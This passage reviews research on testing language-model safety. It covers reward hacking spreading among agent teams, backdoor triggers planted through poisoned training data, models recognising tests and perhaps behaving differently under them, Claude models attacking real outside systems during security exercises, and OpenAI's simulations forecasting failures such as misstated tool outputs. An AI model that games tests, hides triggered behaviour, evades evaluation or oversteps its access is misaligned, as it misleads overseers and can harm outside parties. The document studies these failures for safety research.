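Length is hard to vary alone because longer conversations also contain more content. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that were safe in their first reply were not always safe later, when a user kept pursuing the same harmful goal. The paper attributes this to persistence and makes no claim about length alone. The cancer experiment also varies both, since its conversations escalate from routine questions to dangerous ones. Testers could separate the effects of length and content by also asking the final question after the same number of harmless turns.

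*Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that conversation length had small effects, in both directions, when three models answered yes-or-no questions. When the conversation contained misleading content, Qwen2.5 became slightly less accurate as it grew longer (a coefficient of −0.01) and less likely to answer "I don't know". Phi-4 became more accurate with length in every condition. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites a larger effect, an average drop of 39% in task performance when instructions are spread over several turns, but this measures competence, not safety.

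### Instructions

A single sentence from an operator can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *History Anchors* (2026), models read a history of unsafe decisions and then chose one of four possible next actions, in 100 scenarios per model. When the system prompt also asked them to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour, several leading models chose an unsafe action 91% to 98% of the time. The added sentence doesn't explain all of these choices, since under a neutral prompt Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still chose an unsafe action in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. The result also depends on combining the request with an unsafe history, because the same request should be harmless after a history of safe decisions.

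*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) shows how combining different treatments can hide an effect. Three models cheated on tasks in 68% of runs without added pressure. Repeated failure and criticism raised this to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. The planned analysis grouped both treatments as "pressure", which diluted the effect of failure and criticism. Another cue, meant to suggest that someone was guarding against misconduct, reduced GPT-5.6's cheating from 97% to 75% but had no clear effect on the DeepSeek and Qwen models. These patterns were found after the main results were known, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

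### Chat and tools

The largest effects come from tools. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that, with the same model and requests, refusals of harmful requests fell from 58% in chat format to 3% in agent format. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), violations rose from 0% in text to as much as 85% with tools. The 0% is partly true by definition, because a model without tools can't carry out a forbidden operation. However, the same prompts did produce refusals in text.

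Calling a tool may account for only a small part of this. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) tested nine open models both when the model fetched a web page with a tool and when the user's message contained the same text, labelled as tool output. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the tool call raised the average by at most 0.33, and for two models the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The large change in refusals would then come mostly from other parts of the agent format, such as the descriptions of available tools. That fits the earlier finding that refusals change as soon as a tool is available.

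### A teammate who cheats

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence that other agents are part of the context. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Vaid forbade agents to work around the tests and told them to report a problem they couldn't solve. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

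Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The cheats in these teams arose by themselves, perhaps on the problems where cheating was easiest, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record, with 78 agents per condition:

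| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna is probably an effect of context too. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

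One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%, which supports this. But agents can also learn from the record how to pass an otherwise impossible test. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

The effect of a warning depended on whether the record marked the cheat as accepted. After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. Testing warnings under only one of these conditions would have been misleading.

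Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task. About 80% of the agents in the study used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results show that a rate measured on a lone agent can be far too low for the same model in a team, but they don't give a cheating rate for agent teams in general.

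### Behaviour trained to depend on a trigger

Researchers sometimes build a trigger into a model on purpose to study how well safety methods work against it. "Sleeper Agents" (2024) trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training could leave the hidden behaviour in place.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that such a trigger can arise from training data whose parts seem harmless when tested separately. In one demonstration, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user with a certain name. The lists contained no German. A small model trained only on these lists never answered in German, and neither did one trained only on ordinary lists for other users. A model trained on both answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned the name and to none that didn't.

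Clarke and colleagues suggest that, because the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned examples, training can attribute the German influence to the task, which is absent from normal conversation. In their account, the ordinary lists leave the name as the likely cause because they include the same task without that influence.

They found a weaker version of the effect with harmful behaviour. Their poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked for this. Under that prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3% of the time before this training, 6.7% after training on the poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples. A developer who tested the poisoned data alone could therefore wrongly approve it. Under a normal prompt, the mixture had almost no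 effect. The language experiments used only two small models, so the size of the effect in larger ones is unknown.

Testers may not need the exact trigger to elicit misaligned answers. A prompt that resembled the training prompt produced them 9.5% of the time, about twice the untrained model's rate.

### Features and combinations that nobody tries

All these experiments depend on choosing the right feature to vary. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that the same model, with the same settings and prompt, appeared to answer differently depending on the date, possibly because OpenAI had changed its safety filters. Few testers would have listed the date as a feature. Another easily missed feature is whether a prompt looks like a test, which *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) varied together with language.

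Attempts to fix a model can make the relevant feature harder to guess. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three common remedies for models that had learned broad misbehaviour: mixing in harmless data, further training on good behaviour, and explicitly requesting the bad behaviour during training so that the model links it to the request. After each remedy, a model could pass standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contained certain cues from its training. These cues were hard to list in advance, and the earlier bound on hidden triggers shows why random tests may miss them.

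Even with a complete list of features, testers usually can't try every combination. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. Changing one feature at a time takes 21 conditions but reveals no interactions. Eight carefully chosen conditions can include every pair of settings at least once, but they leave most larger combinations untested. For example, an assistant might fail only in a long conversation in Amharic, with tools, after a teammate has cheated. That is one of 77,520 possible combinations of four settings.

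## Experiments on whether models recognise a test

Testers can vary the language, length and tools of a request, but every request they send is still a test. A model that can recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave well only while it is being tested. To do this, it must tell tests from real use, do so without being asked, and then change its behaviour. Researchers have studied each step, and the evidence is strongest for the first.

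### Telling a test from real use

In the simplest experiment, researchers show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) were the first to measure this systematically, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method and found two sources of bias in it.

Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge them. Each judge answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose seemed to be practical work or assessment. The transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to a test. The choice of questions was one source of bias, because a set that suits one model can work badly for another, so they chose the best of 20 candidate sets for each judge. Using the same set for every judge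 could lower the measured ability by up to 0.08 on the scale below.

That scale is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Suppose three test transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

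The judges' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models, so later models may do better still.

The mix of transcripts probably helped the judges a little. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest were agent sessions. Labelling every chat a test and every agent session real, without using any other information, would give an AUROC of about 0.60.

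The other source of bias was the model that wrote the transcript. In a separate experiment, six models each judged real-use transcripts from all six. Which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores, but it should have accounted for none because every transcript came from real use. All six judges found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. A developer who compares a new model's test transcripts with an older model's real conversations may therefore be partly measuring how well the judge recognises a writing style. Having another model rewrite the last few replies did not remove the effect, so Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family.

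Formatting can mislead in a similar way. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On ordinary chat transcripts, 24 of the models beat chance at recognising tests, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On prompts where test questions could look casual and real questions could look like benchmark items, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. Many of these models had apparently been recognising the format of an exam. This is still a problem for testers, because a model that reacts to exam formatting may behave differently in any test that uses it.

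### Recognition without being asked

A model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question unless asked. Researchers therefore also search models' written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Counting such remarks gives a lower limit on awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking the model directly gives something closer to an upper limit, if it answers honestly.

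The two measures can move in opposite directions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card (2026):

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Identifies a single test conversation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

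Someone who tracked only the first row would conclude that awareness had fallen. The last row is hard to interpret without knowing how often each model mistakes a real conversation for a test.

A model's internal activity might show that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair mentioned a real user, and the other mentioned an AI evaluator. The average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity for a new prompt lies along it. In each of six open models, the probe at the best layer separated real chats from items in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7.

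However, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The probe's reading also barely predicted which answers would show awareness. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than with a random direction. The models may have recognised tests without saying so, or the probe may have picked up some other difference between chats and benchmark items.

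Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found a way to check such probes. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. For each prompt, the symbol shows whether a method that examines the model's internals should detect that the model took it for a test. The researchers tried ten probes and two other kinds of method, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

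When the instructions identified the model as one that uses the symbol, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It appeared in 14.8% of answers to real user prompts. The model treated exam questions as tests but mostly missed a standard safety test. Other models may behave differently, but this result shows why an awareness score from exam questions may be a poor guide to whether a model recognises safety tests.

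### Whether behaviour changes

Telling a model outright that it is being tested can make it refuse more requests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* gave four open models harmful requests with added notes. A note describing the conversation as a scored safety evaluation raised the refusal rate by an average of 14.4 percentage points in five Indian languages and by 10.6 points in English. Across all six languages, a note that responses were logged to improve the service raised it by 2.5 points, while a note that an AI safety team reviewed the logs raised it by 7.1. The evaluation note also raised refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages from 6.9% to 11.3%.

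Such a note identifies a test and also hints at what the reviewers want. Nayan and colleagues found a reason to take this seriously. Across 35 models, compliance with harmful requests averaged 18.0% with no added framing, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If models were behaving well only for tests, saying that the situation was real should have raised compliance. A simpler explanation is that either statement makes the request seem more serious.

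Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) concluded that evaluation awareness has a limited effect on behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues reported that inserting statements of awareness into the reasoning of open models, or removing them, had at most small effects on the answers. This intervention is narrower than a note in the prompt. It changes what the model has written about the test, but not the features of the prompt that suggest a test.

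Other researchers use activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity directly. While the model writes, they add or subtract a direction associated with tests. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to add a certain kind of annotation to its code only during tests. Steering it towards "real use" reduced the annotations even when the prompt still indicated a test. This shows that steering can work, but on a behaviour the researchers had trained into the model.

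Results with ordinary models are less consistent. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model towards awareness of being tested lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, but suppressing that awareness left the score almost unchanged, which is weak evidence that awareness had been hiding bad behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found the opposite effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where harmful requests succeeded more often after steering towards "test" and less often after steering towards "real use".

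Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, explain much of the disagreement. They looked for neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning. Without intervention, 12.6% to 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 of these neurons at their ordinary level cut this to at most 1.4%.

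In one of the models, QwQ-32B, refusals fell too, even in responses that didn't mention a test. The loss of the written statements explained only 4% to 10% of that fall. About half came from the loss of the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, since many refusals returned when the researchers preserved that contribution. A drop in refusals after steering therefore doesn't show that awareness caused the earlier refusals. This also fits the small effects that Knecht and colleagues found, because editing the text doesn't change the neurons.

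A steering direction can be unspecific in other ways. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b with features related to flattery raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming.

The studies also measure different abilities. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness across their models. Models that were better at identifying tests were less easily swayed by the framing of harmful requests, but the other 14 pairs of measures were not significantly correlated. For example, probe readings did not predict which models could identify tests when asked. A model's "awareness score" could therefore be high or low depending on which measure the tester chose.

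### Mistaking real systems for a test

A model can also make the opposite error and treat the real world as a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

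In July, Anthropic explained the first three incidents by saying that the models appeared to believe their targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their outputs.

The most detailed findings concern an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed the evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% of it to be from real systems.

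Anthropic then replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its most harmful plan. When given added evidence that the systems were real, the model said they might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, as before. Telling the model directly that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out. The model's statements about whether the systems were real were therefore a poor guide to its actions.

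In one of the other incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In another, an internal research model first decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. In most replays of the incident it carried on, so it may have stopped only by chance.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. The test therefore can't show how often these models would do the same if they believed everything was real.

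A model that suspects it is being tested may refuse harmful requests more often, but it may also take harmful actions more often if it thinks they have no consequences. Testers therefore can't assume that awareness of a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

### What recognition does to a safety claim

In January 2026, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Its preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often included a suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. According to the summary in Anthropic's system card, the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. The UK institute found such remarks in only 2.3% of its own conversations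 with an early version of Opus 4.6, so the rate depends heavily on the test.

Even a model that recognises many tests can provide some evidence. Suppose an assistant recognises a share *r* of its tests, never fails in those, and never suspects a test in real use. If the unrecognised tests otherwise resemble real use, then

failure rate in use = failure rate in tests / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 90%, an assistant that misstates its tools in 1 of 10,000 test responses does so in 1 of 1,000 real ones. To support the assistant claim with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300,000 clean responses instead of 30,000. If *r* is 100%, no number of clean responses is enough. The earlier theorem on normative indistinguishability describes this case.

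Nobody knows *r*. Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested gives a figure that may be far too low, asking the model whether it is being tested gives one that may be too high, and internal probes are not yet reliable enough to determine the true value. A developer who has measured only stated awareness should therefore not use it to adjust a failure rate.

### Making tests harder to recognise

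Developers can instead try to make *r* smaller. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) deals with automated audits, in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools. In the paper's first remedy, the auditor drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the model under test criticises the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use.

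To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

| Model under test | Audit wins before | Audit wins after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

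The method helps, but the models could still usually recognise the audit. It also takes about as many resources as giving the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, and the audits tended to drift from the behaviour they were supposed to test.

More realistic audits also found different problems. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden inside routine work, whereas in the ordinary audits the harm was explicit and the model refused. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour than in the ordinary audits, partly because the realistic ones left out the dramatic situations that had provoked such behaviour.

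The second remedy places the model inside a real coding tool, such as Claude Code, with the instructions and tool descriptions it would receive in use. In coding audits, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining the two remedies worked better than either alone.

Testers can also start from real material. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues real sessions and checks whether the continuation makes them look less realistic. Williams and colleagues built their tests from real ChatGPT traffic.

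Suppressing test awareness inside the model is riskier because, as Feng and colleagues showed, it can also remove refusals that the model would make in real use. The test could then make the model look less safe than it is. Preserving the neurons' contribution to refusal fixed only about half of this problem.

A less demanding check compares the most test-like questions with the rest. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of how further training changes a model's behaviour, and found that answers to the most test-like questions changed at least as much as answers to the rest. But all of the questions were recognisable as tests, so the comparison could have missed an effect they shared.

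## Forecasting a language model's failures before release and checking them afterwards

A developer can check how well a test predicts a model's behaviour in use by recording the expected failure rate before release and measuring the actual rate afterwards. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a method they call deployment simulation, in which a new model answers messages that users sent to an older one.

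### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind, have a grader with fixed instructions count the replies that show it. Their share is the forecast.
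5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

The first step deals with much of the problem of context because real conversations come in many languages and lengths, in roughly the right proportions. Nobody has to list the features that might matter.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts covered 20 categories: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine other behaviours, such as misstating what a tool returned.

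The researchers made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. They registered the forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, but then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore made blind, but not strictly before release.

The fifth step can't reveal grader error, because a grader that misses failures before release will probably miss a similar share afterwards.

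### More common or less common

The simplest forecast to use in a release decision is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual adversarial prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the adversarial prompts did so in seven (54%).

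Three of the adversarial prompts' six misses occurred because the prompts about extremism produced no failures in any model and so couldn't indicate a change. That is a weakness, but without extremism the scores are nine and seven out of ten, a much smaller difference.

The rates themselves were less consistent. These are six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
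|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates tool outputs | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricates facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For the assistant claim in the first row, the simulation correctly forecast that the rate would roughly triple. In the last row, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched.

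Across 60 pairs of category and model, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any guess that preserves this order will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

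### No better than assuming no change

Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers predicted that their simulation forecasts would beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same. They scored each method by the probability it gave the observed counts. The simulation forecasts did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66), so the study doesn't support the prediction.

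Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most. For the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to GPT-5.2's real rate than the assumption of no change in eight, compared with three of the other nine. But before release, a developer knows only which categories the simulation predicts will change, not which ones will. The simulation implied a change of at least 1.5 times in eight categories, and its forecast was more accurate than the assumption of no change in only four of them.

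Part of the forecasting error is a consistent bias, which developers can partly remove. For harassment, the simulations gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, but the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate suggests a large fall, while comparing the two simulated rates suggests almost no change, which is much closer to the actual increase. For this reason, OpenAI now compares simulations with each other.

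The simulation predicted rates better than the adversarial prompts did in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). But the researchers corrected a mistake in the adversarial estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this result as confirmatory. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times larger.

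### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed. The researchers separated these causes by also simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Let *A* be the original forecast, *B* the rate in this second simulation and *C* the real rate. Then

*C*/*A* = (*C*/*B*) × (*B*/*A*)

*C* and *B* involve the same model and the same mix of conversations, so *C*/*B* measures the error from the simulated environment. *B* and *A* use the same environment, so *B*/*A* measures the effect of the change in conversations.

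For calculator hacking, *C*/*A* is 35.2/1.7, or about 21. The change in conversations accounted for a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. The two errors can also cancel. If a simulation detects only half of the real cases but the old conversations provoke twice as many, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

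Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They have since fixed it, so if they are right, later forecasts should have fewer very large errors. Errors caused by changes in users' conversations may be harder to reduce. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed its system prompts during those weeks. Forecasting from only the most recent conversations might help, but they can't show how people will use a feature that doesn't exist yet.

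The third step, the automated search, has succeeded once so far. Run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it would have discovered calculator hacking before that model's release. This test was also done in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

### Tools that nobody can replay

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and modify files, and the files and services have changed by the time of the test. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

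Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to online services. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, its coding agent. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the ideal of 50%, at which the judge does no better than chance.

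The result applies only to that judge, since a better one might notice differences it missed. For newer models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated continuation won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026) and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

### Whether the model notices

Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in its written reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

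This was an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might notice the difference. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The simulation may not explain the whole gap, because Astra may mention the possibility of a test more often than the various models that produced those sessions. Even so, the ChatGPT result may not carry over to coding.

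### Conversations the study left out

The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, OpenAI staff, temporary chats, file attachments, Codex and the API, through which other companies build products on the model. The experiment with coding sessions was separate.

These exclusions remove some of the contexts most likely to change behaviour. Companies that use the API write their own instructions and supply their own tools, both of which had large effects in the experiments described earlier. An assistant that misquotes an attached contract wouldn't appear in the results. If the excluded traffic made up half of all responses and failed five times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate would be three times the forecast, even if the forecast were correct for the traffic it covered.

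The simulation also replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it can't show how a user would react or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

### Forecasts by outsiders

Outside researchers can't sample OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had each of three models write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Forecasts from the public data were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower failure rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

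Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. For six categories related to tool use, including misstating what a tool returned, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains mostly short chats, which give a model little opportunity for such mistakes. An outsider could therefore use WildChat for a rough check on hateful replies, but not for the assistant claim.

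Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, though this increase could be due to chance. The error rose more for some behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, as one would expect when the grader can't see whether the model was uncertain.

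### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI still publishes forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, but has had difficulty checking them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave estimated rates and warned that some had significant biases. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed its simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with the real rates, so it never completed the fifth step for GPT-5.5. A developer could avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old software and graders until the check is done.

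The GPT-5.6 card instead compared GPT-5.5's real rates with those in a new simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. These figures suggest that the simulated environment is fairly accurate, but they don't test forecasting because they leave out the error that arises when conversations change.

Coding inside OpenAI allows a closer comparison. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's actual use. This agrees with the earlier study's finding that simulation can predict the direction of a change. But some of the sessions used in the simulation came from staff already using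 an early version of Sol, so the simulation wasn't purely a forecast.

All these comparisons come from one company, which graded its own models. They can include only models that people went on to use. In September 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model didn't meet safety standards. Nobody will learn how often the model would have misbehaved in public use. If developers hold back the models with the worst forecasts, readers will learn little from the published record about how accurate such forecasts are.

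### Rare and severe failures

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a model causes a disaster once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. A service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten disasters a day.

Sampling more of an older model's conversations would help forecast a new model's failures only if the dangerous situation occurs in them. It may not, because users may not have asked the older model for something it couldn't do, and attackers will change their methods to suit the new model. In a stress test, testers create the dangerous situation on purpose instead of waiting for it to arise.

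The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same model. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses (0.063%) as severely misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute instead gave Astra difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra carried out simulated attacks on outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the exercise was simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one.

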